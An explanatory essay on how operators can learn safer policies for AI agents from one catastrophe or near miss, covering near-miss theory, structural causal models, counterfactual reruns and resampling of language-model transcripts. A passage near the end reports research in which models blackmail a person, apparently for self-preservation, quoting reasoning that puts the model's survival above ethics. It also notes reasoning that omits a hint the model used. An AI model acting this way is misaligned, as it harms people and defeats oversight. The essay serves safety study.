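# Learning safer agent policies from a single catastrophe or near miss

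## What one episode can and cannot show

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other software, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Most runs end well or fail harmlessly. Occasionally an agent does serious damage or comes close to it, and its operators then have to make it safer using very little evidence, often one recorded case. They can draw on methods from several fields. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how to reason about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward, has techniques for avoiding rare disasters. Investigators in aviation and nuclear power have spent decades learning from similarly few accidents.

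An *episode* is one run of an agent from start to finish. Its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of what the agent observed and did, also called a transcript when the agent is a language model. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. That rule may be an instruction that engineers wrote or an unwritten tendency that the model acquired in training.

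A *catastrophe* is an outcome so bad that a single occurrence is unacceptable. The researcher Paul Christiano used the word in this sense in a model of learning with catastrophes. A *barrier* is anything that can stop a failure from becoming a catastrophe, such as a backup or a human reviewer. A *near miss* is an episode that went most of the way to a catastrophe before a safeguard, a person or chance stopped it. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) similarly defines a near miss as an almost complete progression of events that one further event would have turned into an accident.

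Near misses stop short of harm for different reasons. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, distinguishes cases where an aggravating factor happened to be absent from cases where a mitigating factor worked. A driver who runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody was lucky that no other car was crossing. A steam pipe that broke at the Millstone 2 nuclear plant in the mid-1990s hurt no one because the workers were at lunch. Their absence prevented injuries, as a barrier would have, but engineers would not rely on it in a safety plan.

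### Why severe failures leave so little data

Severe failures are rare, and in a well-run system they get rarer. The Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) describes this as a problem for aviation, because an industry that learns mainly from accidents has less to learn from as it improves.

Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, lists several obstacles to learning from accidents besides their rarity. Organisations normally learn by trial and error, but accidents are too harmful for that. Redundant layers of protection hide signs of danger, because a backup that prevents a loss also makes the underlying fault look minor. And where managers use the same reports to find causes and to discipline staff, people have a reason to keep quiet.

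The usual remedy is to study near misses, since there are more of them. Corcoran's rule of thumb, which he calls anecdotal, is that each step down in severity, from accident to near miss to lesser breach, multiplies the number of events by about ten. But someone has to record the near misses, and for AI this mostly does not happen. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance like those in mature high-risk industries. Definitions of an incident also vary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers only harm that occurred. AI companies published accounts of a number of agent incidents in 2026, but these voluntary accounts fall far short of routine surveillance.

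### An agent that deletes a table

Suppose a company has an agent that runs database migrations, which are changes to how a database is organised, such as splitting one table into two. In 1 of every 500 runs, the agent's login credentials point to the live database that customers depend on, and the agent deletes a live table. A backup restores the table 90% of the time. The catastrophe is a permanent loss, which happens the other 10% of the time.

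The operators do not know these rates. In 500 runs they have seen one deletion, and the backup worked.

They could switch to a policy under which the agent checks which database it has reached before changing anything. The check catches the fault 95% of the time and adds one minute to each run.

Each migration is an episode, and the log of commands and replies is its trajectory. The backup is a barrier, and the single deletion was a near miss. The numbers are invented, but accidents of this kind have happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable.

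### Possible, how, how often

The operators might hope to learn from their one deletion whether such a failure can happen at all, how it happened, and how often it will happen again. Their evidence is much better for some of these questions than for others.

A single episode proves that the failure is possible, provided the operators are sure that the log is genuine. This matters because designers routinely rule failures out on paper. Corcoran observes that before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, few if any reactor engineers would have believed that operators could miss the symptoms of a relief valve stuck open, or that they would reduce the flow of replacement coolant when the signs pointed to a shortage of it.

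A near miss can also overturn an assumption. Pilots told the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential program run by NASA, that they had almost lost control in the turbulence behind a Boeing 757 while following at the prescribed distance. These were skilled pilots, so the distance was evidently not always safe, and people could see this without knowing how often such incidents happened. The reports did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, and Tamuz recounts that corrective action came only after several accidents.

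An episode proves only that the events in it can happen. The database operators know that their agent can delete a live table, but they have never seen a permanent loss. They believe one is possible only because they know from elsewhere that backups sometimes fail. They also have no reason to think the danger has passed. In January 2002 a woman died in an operating room at St. Raphael Hospital in Connecticut after receiving nitrous oxide instead of oxygen, and three days later a second woman died in the same room in the same way. Corcoran uses the case to show that uncorrected causes may still be present.

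How the failure came about is harder to establish. The operators can expect to recover only part of the explanation, and how much depends largely on what records they kept. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three kinds: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include training data, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent met on this occasion. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The deletion could involve all three. For example, the connecting code may have loaded the wrong credentials, the live database may have had a name much like the test copy's, and the agent may have read that name and wrongly concluded that it was working on the test copy.

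To test such guesses, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Public incident databases rarely hold this material. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases usually lack the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Even a developer with all this material may be unsure of the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company tentatively suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

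Even a complete log may not show which conditions mattered, because accidents tend to have many causes at once. A study of aircraft certification by the US National Academies describes accidents as chains of events, with an average of just under 4 links and as many as 20 in some American crashes that destroyed the aircraft. In one case, where a plane under control flew into the ground, an official commission found at least 10 essential causes, and the absence of any one of them would have prevented the crash. Looking for a single cause would therefore be a mistake, and investigators cannot tell from the crash alone which of the causes are common and which were a fluke of that day. Tamuz similarly notes that in a single complicated accident it may be hard to tell whether an earlier condition was a precursor or a coincidence. If the agent was also running an unusually long migration when it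 deleted the table, the operators cannot tell from this one log whether the length mattered.

One episode contains almost no information about how often the failure will recur. Estimating a frequency requires a denominator, and a Flight Safety Foundation example shows how easily people forget it. In air traffic control sector BLUE, 70% of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending; in sector RED, 50% do. Asked which sector has the worse problem with climbs and descents, most people in workshop audiences pick BLUE. Data from flights without incidents reverse that answer. Aircraft in BLUE spend 70% of their flight time climbing or descending, so the incidents are in proportion. Aircraft in RED spend only 10% of their flight time climbing or descending, yet half the incidents happen then.

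The database operators are better off than most because they know there were 500 runs. Even so, a true deletion rate well above or well below 1 in 500 could easily have produced the single deletion they saw. Most of what they know about the rate comes from the 499 runs without a deletion, which make a very frequent fault implausible. They know even less about how reliable the backup is, because they have seen it work only once.

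Outsiders who rely on reports are in a worse position, because the number of reports in a voluntary scheme rises and falls with people's incentives to file them. Tamuz therefore treats such schemes as good for discovering precursors but unreliable for counting them. For AI, there is also no settled view of what to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many deployments of the same model. If a hundred companies run the same migration agent and each loses a table for the same reason, a count of either 1 or 100 incidents is defensible.

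### Getting more out of a single event

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) is a classic statement in management research of the idea that an organisation can learn from very few events. It examines how organisations turn infrequent events into interpretations of history. Both "one" and "fewer" apply to the database operators, who have had one deletion and no permanent losses.

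March and colleagues describe two broad strategies: experiencing the event more richly and simulating experience that the organisation never had. *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly* (Beck and Plowman, 2009) divides the first strategy into three parts. An organisation can take in more aspects of the event, ideally by asking questions while it is still unfolding. It can collect more interpretations from a larger and more varied group of people. It can also consider more preferences, since people disagree about how good or bad an outcome was.

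Examining more aspects of a unique event means, in the Flight Safety Foundation's paraphrase, treating it as a detailed story instead of a single data point. The deletion is one event in the operators' statistics, but it consists of a long series of smaller ones: the credentials load, the connection opens, the agent reads a list of tables, it reasons about where it is, it issues the command, an alarm sounds, and someone starts the restore. Each of these events and the connections between them can be inspected.

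Different specialists will interpret the same log differently. A security engineer may see login details that should never have had permission to delete. A database administrator may see two systems with confusingly similar names, and a model developer may see an agent that acted on an assumption it could have checked. All of them can be right, and each interpretation suggests a different repair. Beck and Plowman argue that organisations miss what is new in a rare event when they interpret it only from the top down, citing the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as a cautionary case.

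Whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends on preferences. Someone has to decide whether an hour without the table was a nuisance or a catastrophe, and the customer and the migration team may well disagree.

Simulated experience covers events that nearly happened and wholly hypothetical histories. The reasoning, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains, is that what happened was one draw from a distribution of possible events, and understanding the risk requires considering the draws that did not come up. Of these, the operators care most about the run in which the agent deletes the table and the backup fails, which differs from what they saw in one respect.

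March and colleagues caution that the methods they observed are not guaranteed to produce agreement, valid knowledge or better performance. Their caution is justified because a hundred details from one episode are not a hundred independent observations. They all come from the same run, with the same credentials and the same chance events. Extra interpretations add hypotheses, which is useful when the true one might otherwise go unconsidered, but they don't add evidence for choosing among them. Richer experience therefore helps mostly with explaining how the failure happened, and hardly at all with estimating how often it will recur.

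Another risk of imagined histories is that people can imagine nearly anything. Whether "the backup would have failed" or "the agent would have noticed, had it checked" is true of this particular run depends on what causes what inside the system. The operators need an explicit account of those causes before they can work out what a different choice would have led to.

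## Working out what a different choice would have led to

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in the same episode if one thing had been different. The database operators want to know whether their table would have survived if the agent had first checked which database it had reached. They cannot repeat that day, but they can write down how each event in the migration depended on earlier events and on chance, then rerun this written version with one line changed.

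### Rerunning the episode with the same luck

A *structural causal model* is a written version of this kind. It computes each event from its direct causes plus a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. For an agent that acts step by step, the main equation is

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, Aₜ is the agent's action, Uₜ is the noise and f is a fixed rule. Since f is deterministic, anyone who knew the noise could compute the exact result of any other action. The policy also has an equation, and trying out a new policy means replacing only that equation.

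An ordinary predictive model gives the probability of each next state after each action. It can forecast a new run, but it can't replay a past run with a different action, because it has no way to record the chance events of that run and apply them to the alternative.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the standard three-step procedure. In the database example, three things depend on chance: whether the credentials point to the live database (1 run in 500), whether a check would catch this if the agent made one (95%), and whether the backup would restore a deleted table (90%).

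1. *Infer the noise from what happened.* The agent deleted a live table, so the credentials were certainly wrong. The backup restored the table, so on this occasion the backup worked. The agent made no check, so the log contains nothing about whether a check would have caught the fault, and that probability stays at 95%.
2. *Change the action.* The operators insert the check before the first command and alter nothing else.
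3. *Recompute.* The credentials are wrong again. With probability 0.95 the check catches the fault and the table survives. Otherwise the agent deletes the table and the backup restores it, as it did before.

Checking first would have saved this table with probability 0.95. It would not have prevented a permanent loss, because the backup works in both versions of the episode. Rerunning a near miss with the same luck produces at worst another near miss. To study the catastrophe, the operators also have to change whether the backup works.

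The calculation also assumes that this fault is typical. If the agent confused two databases because their names were nearly identical, a check that relied on reading the name might fail for the same reason, and 0.95 would be too high.

### Training on scenarios that occurred

Buesing, Weber and colleagues at DeepMind turned the three steps into a training method in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018). They inferred situations from logged episodes and worked out how a different policy would have done in each. Engineers often train policies on situations generated by a model of the environment instead, which reduces the real experience needed, but these situations can be unrealistic or even impossible. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* calls the noise a *scenario*, meaning everything about the environment that the agent cannot influence.

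The researchers tested the method on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10-by-10 grid. It cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. At every step, each tile had a 90% chance of looking empty to the agent, whatever was on it. The scenario to infer was the starting layout.

A model that generated layouts from scratch produced many that had no solution, and its estimates of how well a policy would perform were badly wrong. Inferring the layout from a full 50-step episode made the estimates accurate. The usual method that needs no model reweights logged episodes by how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. It failed, with relative errors above 0.8, because the logs came from an agent that moved at random and rarely did anything a competent player would do.

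For training, the algorithm inferred a layout from each logged episode and simulated ten alternative attempts at it, using a mixture of the current policy and an expert policy trained beforehand. It then shifted the current policy towards the attempts that scored well. The resulting policy beat one trained on invented layouts and one trained on layouts guessed from the first observation alone.

The researchers gave the algorithm the true rules of the game and trained the component that infers layouts on the true hidden layouts. Few accident investigators have such advantages, and real logs would not contain the hidden layouts. Buesing and colleagues regard accurate inference of the noise as probably their most restrictive assumption. A mistaken inference can attribute a bad outcome to the agent's action when the environment caused it, which makes the predictions for other actions too optimistic.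 The database operators could easily make this mistake. If the network had switched the connection to the live database only after login, an early check would have passed and the agent would still have deleted the table.

### The best action in hindsight and the best policy

Buesing and colleagues prove that averaging a change's counterfactual effect over all the episodes a policy produces gives its effect on new runs, if the model is correct. In 499 of the operators' 500 runs, the credentials were right, so the check would have made no difference. In the remaining run, it would have saved the table with probability 0.95. The average is 0.95 divided by 500, or 0.19%.

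The check would therefore have had a 95% chance of helping in the episode under discussion, but it has a 0.19% chance of helping in the next one. Whether it is worth having depends on the second probability.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Live table deleted | 1 run in 500 | 1 run in 10,000 |
| Table permanently lost | 1 run in 5,000 | 1 run in 100,000 |
| Added time | none | 1 minute per run |

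The check lowers the chance of a permanent loss by 0.00019 per run, so it prevents about one such loss every 5,263 runs. It adds one minute to each run, or about 88 hours over those runs. If the operators count only permanent losses, the check is worth running when they would give up more than about 88 hours of work to avoid one. Over the same runs, it also prevents nine deletions that the backup would have repaired. If each repair takes an hour, the threshold falls to about 79 hours.

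A policy can use only what the agent can observe when it acts, so the best action in hindsight may not make a usable policy. In this episode, cancelling that day's migration would have been better than running the check, because it would certainly have saved the table. But a company that needs migrations can't cancel them all, and the agent can cancel just the ones with wrong credentials only if it can recognise them beforehand. The investigator now knows more than the agent could observe, and this is true even of an investigator free of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable.

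*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) builds this distinction into a tool for diagnosing failures. Given a sequence of actions that ended badly, it searches for similar sequences that would have ended well and gives each one two scores. *Validity* is whether the new sequence avoids the failure under the same chance events as the original episode. *Stochastic uncertainty*, despite its name, is the probability of avoiding the failure across other possible chance events. In the paper's farming example, a plant died during sunny weather. Watering it more at the start might have saved it in that weather, and stochastic uncertainty measures how often the extra water would save it across all the weather that could have occurred.

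The tool also favours small, recent changes, because it isn't useful to learn that a car would not have crashed if it had never moved. This preference makes the advice easier to follow, but the tool will tend to miss the most useful change when it comes well before the last few actions, as it may in an accident that developed over a long time.

### Why the data do not settle the counterfactual

So far the operators have had a model they trusted. Now suppose they have two backup systems, A and B, and years of records showing that each restores a table 90% of the time. Only one system runs on each occasion. One day A fails and the table is lost. Would B have saved it?

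We cannot tell from the records whether B would have worked. If both systems fail on the same occasions, perhaps because they rely on the same storage, B would have failed too. If their failures are unrelated, B would have worked with probability 0.9. If they never fail together, B would certainly have worked. All three possibilities predict the same 90% success rate for each system, and more records of the same kind would not distinguish them, because nobody ever sees both systems attempt the same restore.

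*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses a small example to prove that two models can give each action the same spread of outcomes but differ on what a different choice would have led to. Let the noise U be a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. In the first model, both of two actions produce the outcome U. In the second, one action produces U and the other produces −U. Because the curve is symmetric, each action has the same spread of outcomes in both models. But switching actions would never change the outcome in the first model and almost always would in the second.

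The ambiguity affects decisions about safety. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm as an action leaving an individual worse off than a baseline action would have. An action can be better on average and still harm many people. In the paper's invented example of four patients treated at two points in time, giving everyone surgery both times yields the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery is the worse choice in half the cases. Giving surgery only the first time yields 29 and halves the harm.

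The frequency of harm depends on how strongly an individual's outcomes under the two actions are correlated, which cannot be determined from the data. Suppose one action is better by one unit on average, and outcomes under each action follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Under the formula Li and colleagues use, the better action harms about 1% of individuals if the correlation is 0.9, 24% if it is zero and 30% if it is −0.9. They recommend trying a range of plausible correlations and checking whether the conclusion still holds. For the two backups, that would mean asking engineers how much hardware the systems share.

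### Picking one model or bounding them all

Many researchers instead choose one noise model and accept its answers. A popular choice is the *Gumbel-max* model, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed for this purpose in 2019. Each possible next state s gets a score, and the state with the highest score is the one that occurs:

next state = the s with the largest value of log P(s | state, action) + Gₛ

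P(s | state, action) is the ordinary probability of reaching s. Each Gₛ is a separate random draw from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Using this distribution ensures that each state gets the highest score with probability exactly P(s | state, action). To answer a counterfactual, the investigator infers which draws could have given the observed state the highest score, keeps those draws, and recomputes the scores with the probabilities for the other action.

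The model has a property called *counterfactual stability*, which its users find attractive. A different action can change the observed outcome to another only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. For example, if a patient recovered, and a different treatment would have made recovery more likely and every other outcome less likely, then under the model the patient would still have recovered.

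Backups A and B have identical probabilities, so the Gumbel-max model gives them identical scores, and the same outcome scores highest for both. Since A failed, the model implies that B would certainly have failed too. That is right if the systems share their storage, but badly wrong if they are in different buildings and have nothing in common.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, bound the answer across every noise model that fits. A *Markov decision process* is a step-by-step decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let o be the probability of what was observed, given the action taken, and let q be the probability of the outcome of interest under the alternative action. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

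max(0, (q − (1 − o)) / o) and min(1, q / o)

After A fails, o is 0.1, and q, the chance that B works, is 0.9. The bounds are 0 and 1, so the records don't narrow the probability that B would have worked on this occasion. If A had worked, o would have been 0.9 and the bounds 0.89 and 1. This is a problem for anyone studying severe failures, because o is small when the observed event is rare, and then the bounds are 0 and 1 unless the outcome of interest is either even rarer or almost certain under the alternative.

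The database check is a favourable case because the probability of a deletion is 0.002 without the check and 0.0001 with it. The probability that the table would have been deleted even with the check is therefore at most 0.05, so the check would have saved the table with probability between 0.95 and 1. This probability can exceed 0.95 only if the check sometimes causes deletions in runs that would otherwise have been fine, which the operators can probably rule out.

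Lally and colleagues narrow the intervals with two optional assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an outcome that occurred cannot be less likely in the counterfactual than it ordinarily is, and an outcome that could have occurred but did not cannot be more likely. They introduce monotonicity because the Gumbel-max model gives odd results without it. In a three-state example, two states were equally possible and neither occurred, so the observation gives no reason to favour either. The Gumbel-max model nevertheless raises the probability of one from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowers that of the other.

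They then compute the policy with the best guaranteed result over the whole interval and compare it with the policy that the Gumbel-max model recommends. One of their test problems has two aircraft approaching each other, with the agent flying one of them. Each can climb, descend or hold its altitude, and each manoeuvre works only with some fixed probability. The researchers took three recorded flights and sampled many possible counterfactual versions of each. The lowest total reward that each policy received was the same:

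| Recorded flight | Interval method | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly suboptimal | 231 | 231 |
| "Almost catastrophic" | −776 | −776 |
| Catastrophic | −776 | −776 |

Neither method changed what the agent had done on the slightly suboptimal flight, which reached its goal. On the other two, both methods improved on the recorded flight on average, though the worst sampled result was still very poor. The aircraft results contain no near miss, because every flight in this test problem either reaches the goal or ends in a collision. The label "almost catastrophic" is misleading, since the researchers used it for a flight that collected more reward before colliding.

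The methods differed in their worst-case results over all the permitted noise models. Across 100 random flights, the interval policy averaged −99 and the Gumbel-max policy averaged −221. Some of this advantage seems to come from the two added assumptions. On another 100 flights, the interval policy averaged −104 with both assumptions and −187 with neither.

One small grid world included a true near miss, in which the agent narrowly avoided a dangerous square. In the version where moves often went astray, the interval policy's worst sampled result after this near miss was 14, against −598 for the Gumbel-max policy. The interval policy did so well because it stayed close to the recorded path unless it could guarantee a better result. This is sensible within the rerun, since the same actions with the same noise must produce the same lucky escape. But it would be terrible advice for the next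 run, when the noise may differ, so a method that optimises the rerun of a near miss can end up recommending the same risky actions.

All of this work, from a group at King's College London, assumes that the probabilities for every action in every state are known. The researchers note that errors in those probabilities could lead to a flawed policy. Operators usually lack these probabilities after a single failure in a new system.

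### Two systems that retry failures

Two designs from 2026 use reruns to decide what a failed agent should do differently. WhatIf, by Yang and colleagues, is for robot arms. It infers objects' mass and friction, and the random disturbances at the time, from how the objects moved after an action. It then builds a graph for each alternative action, showing which objects would touch and push which others, and predicts the outcome of every alternative under the same inferred conditions.

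Suppose the arm pushed a red block, which knocked into a blue one. To work out what a grasp would have done, the model keeps the inferred mass and friction, removes the push and the collision from the graph, and adds the contacts of the grasp. Any object that neither action affects keeps its observed position. Comparing plans under the same sampled conditions also takes fewer simulations. If two plans' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across conditions, it takes about a tenth as many as testing each plan under separately sampled conditions.

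WhatIf sorts failures by *regret*, the score the best alternative would have achieved in that situation minus the score of what the robot did. If regret is positive, the choice of action was at fault. If it is zero, no action could have avoided the failure, so the robot needs some other fix, such as a stronger gripper. For a retry, the system keeps the mass and friction, because they will be the same next time, and samples new disturbances.

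The distinction would be valuable to anyone with one failure to explain, but it has two weaknesses. Regret uses information from after the event, so it can be positive even when the robot had no way of knowing better. It also depends on how outcomes under different actions are linked, and Yang and colleagues prove that this link cannot be determined from ordinary data. Their system settles the link by design, letting the action affect the outcome only through the contact graph. The paper describes a planned evaluation that would clone a simulated scene and carry out the alternative actions in it, but it reports no results, so whether the system gives correct answers is unknown.

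*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for simulated driving. The team comes from two German universities and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, which partly funded the work. They started with a policy trained over 100 billion simulated steps by *self-play*, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars. When this policy failed, it was usually because it hesitated. On 1,000 tasks with heavy interaction, each run in eight kinds of traffic, it timed out 23.1% of the time, often while waiting for a gap.

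CounterPlay saves the complete state of the simulation every half second. After a failure, it returns to a saved state from 0.5 to 6 seconds earlier. It picks the last one at which the policy's own running estimate of how well things were going had fallen no more than halfway to its value at the failure. It then reruns the scene from there six times, once in the original driving style and once in each of five styles from cautious to aggressive. The other cars react, and all six runs share the same random draws.

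A retry counts as a success only if the car completes its task without making any other vehicle crash or leave the road, or do so sooner than it otherwise would have. The system then runs the winning style and the original again with new random draws. If the winning style succeeds again, the policy learns to imitate it. During training, 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those passed the second run with the new draws.

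The researchers compared CounterPlay with continued ordinary self-play, training each for one billion steps. The table groups the runs by how they ended before this extra training and shows the share that succeeded afterwards.

| Result before | Share of runs | After more self-play | After CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 23.1% | 4.9% | 45.9% |
| Collision, at fault | 3.8% | 30.0% | 38.9% |
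| Collision, not at fault | 4.5% | 9.3% | 38.0% |
| Left the road | 0.2% | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| Success | 68.4% | 96.3% | 95.1% |

CounterPlay raised the original policy's benchmark score from 58.5 to 66.6 out of 100. Changing style and varying how far back to go both contributed to this gain. The score reached only 59.8 when all retries used the original style, and 62.8 when they always went back exactly one second. Skipping the second run with fresh draws barely changed the score but raised the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.6% to 3.1%.

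The evidence that CounterPlay prevents catastrophes is weaker than its headline gain suggests, because most of the improvement came from cars hesitating less. In the policy's normal driving style, continued self-play ended with slightly fewer at-fault collisions than CounterPlay, 2.2% against 2.6%. CounterPlay also learned from many failures, with about 70 verified repairs in each round of training. Wei and colleagues could restore each scene exactly because it was simulated, whereas an operator with a real-world log has to infer it. For agents built on language models, investigators can partly recreate the situation by resampling, which means restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript.

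### How a human driver would have fared

Companies also use counterfactual simulations to defend or explain their products. In 2021, researchers led by John Scanlon at Waymo, the self-driving car company, published simulations that replaced human drivers with Waymo's software in reconstructed fatal crashes. After one of its cars hit a child, Waymo simulated a human driver in place of its software.

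The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of January 23, 2026. A 9-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed quickly in the middle of the block, passing behind a stopped SUV. A Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching at 17 mph. It braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

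Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car was moving at under 6 mph when it hit the child. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the collision was much milder with the software driving than it would have been with a human driver.

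The post gives the model's result without stating how quickly the imagined driver reacts, how hard that driver brakes or, most importantly, how fast the driver was going when the child appeared. If "the same situation" includes an approach at 17 mph, the comparison tests only the braking and leaves out the possibility that an attentive human, seeing children and a line of stopped cars outside a school, would already have slowed down. The company that operates the car also built the comparison and chose its starting point.

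The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating that earlier choice. In the notice opening its investigation, NHTSA (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and proposes to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school at drop-off time.

A rough calculation suggests that the car would have avoided hitting the child if it had approached about 1 mph slower. This assumes that the car brakes at a constant rate over the same distance as it did that morning, and that the child is in the same place. Under those assumptions, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes as much distance as stopping from just under 16 mph. The figure is only indicative, because the reported speeds are rounded and a slower car would have reached the child at a slightly different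 moment. The speed limit where the collision happened was 25 mph, but according to the NTSB a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet before.

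## Replaying the transcript of a language-model agent

To rerun the database episode, the operators needed an equation for every part of it, including the agent. If the agent runs on a language model, they can use the agent itself instead of an equation for it. A language model has no memory apart from its input text, so an investigator who still has the model and the transcript can return the agent to any point in the episode and let it choose again, which is impossible with a human pilot or driver.

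### Cut, edit, sample and count

A language model writes in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the *sampler* draws one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. An agent's transcript is a long text produced this way, with the tools' outputs inserted among the model's reasoning and commands.

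To resample, the investigator cuts the transcript just before a decision and discards what follows. In the database case, the cut might come after the agent has read the list of tables and before it issues the command to delete one. The investigator leaves the remaining text alone or changes one thing, such as giving the live database a name clearly different from the test copy's. The model then continues from the cut many times, with new random draws each time. A grader, usually another language model with written criteria, reads each continuation and records whether the harmful action recurred.

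When the text is unedited, the share of harmful continuations estimates how likely the action was at that moment. If the agent deletes the table in 95 of 100 continuations, the deletion was nearly inevitable once it had read that list, whereas a count of 2 means the operators were unlucky. Comparing the rates with and without an edit gives an estimate of how much the edited detail mattered. With 100 continuations and a true rate near 50%, chance alone can move each estimate by about ten percentage points either way.

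If a continuation lasts more than one step, something has to answer the agent's commands, and the original tools may no longer exist or may belong to somebody else. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay on investigating bad behaviour by AI models, lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum that operators need to keep. Operators cannot restore the live outside services that the agent contacted, so the essay suggests having a language model imitate those services' replies.

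### New luck or the same luck

A strict counterfactual reuses the noise from the original episode, whereas resampling keeps only the text before the cut and draws new noise for everything after it.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that answers that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is replaced with "purple", an ordinary restart from that word might thank the user and ask a question back. With the original noise, the model continues that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the first answer.

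Chatzi and colleagues reuse the noise by saving the state of the random number generator at each token. Most transcripts lack these saved states, so Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer which random draws could have produced the observed text. Both methods use the Gumbel-max model, and both papers acknowledge that, as with backups A and B, different samplers can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. For the agent's own choices, however, operators can remove this ambiguity in advance by building the sampler to use the Gumbel-max rule. The rule then describes their own program, so they don't have to assume that the noise works this way.

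Replaying with the same noise and replaying with new noise can give different results. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler draws A. An edit then changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. With the same noise, the model is certain to write A again, because the edit made A more likely. With new noise, it writes B 30% of the time. If A stands for deleting the table, the edit would not have prevented the deletion in this run, and an agent in the edited situation would delete its table in 70% of runs.

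*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping the noise token by token can also give silly answers for agents. In its example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual asks how the agent would have acted on meeting a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, so a cautious agent appears reckless. The paper proposes classifying the observed action by its meaning, here cautious or courageous, and carrying that over to the new scene instead of the token.

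Pona and colleagues also prove that their counterfactuals, like those of Buesing and colleagues, average out to the ordinary probabilities under the change. Resampling estimates those probabilities directly, so it doesn't preserve the luck in a near miss. If the agent stopped short of disaster through a lucky choice, most of the continuations will not repeat that choice. But any luck that came before the cut stays in the transcript.

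### Whether a stated reason is a cause

Agents usually write down reasons before they act, but those reasons may not explain the action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested stated reasons by resampling, using a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone over an affair, apparently to protect itself. They took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four models and resampled 100 continuations from every sentence of the reasoning.

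Deleting a sentence is not enough for this test, because the model may write the same thought again a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the thought did not reappear in the rest of the text, and counted the attempts. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took one to four attempts to remove, fewer than any other kind. Removing them completely hardly changed how often the model went on to blackmail. Sentences in which the model formed a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect on how often it blackmailed.

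Macar and colleagues conclude that the declarations of self-interest look more like rationalisations than causes. But their result applies only to the sentences, and a model could respond to a threat without writing about it. In another of their experiments, a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question changed the model's answer even when its reasoning never mentioned the hint.

They also found that the effect of an edit depends on its source. Sentences that people wrote to discourage blackmail, or took from other transcripts, had almost no effect when inserted into the reasoning. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Handwritten text often read as out of place, and the model ignored it or soon overrode it. An edit to the reasoning that doesn't change the model's behavior is therefore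 weak evidence that the idea in it is unimportant. This applies less to edited tool replies, because the model doesn't write those.

### Four security exercises that reached real systems

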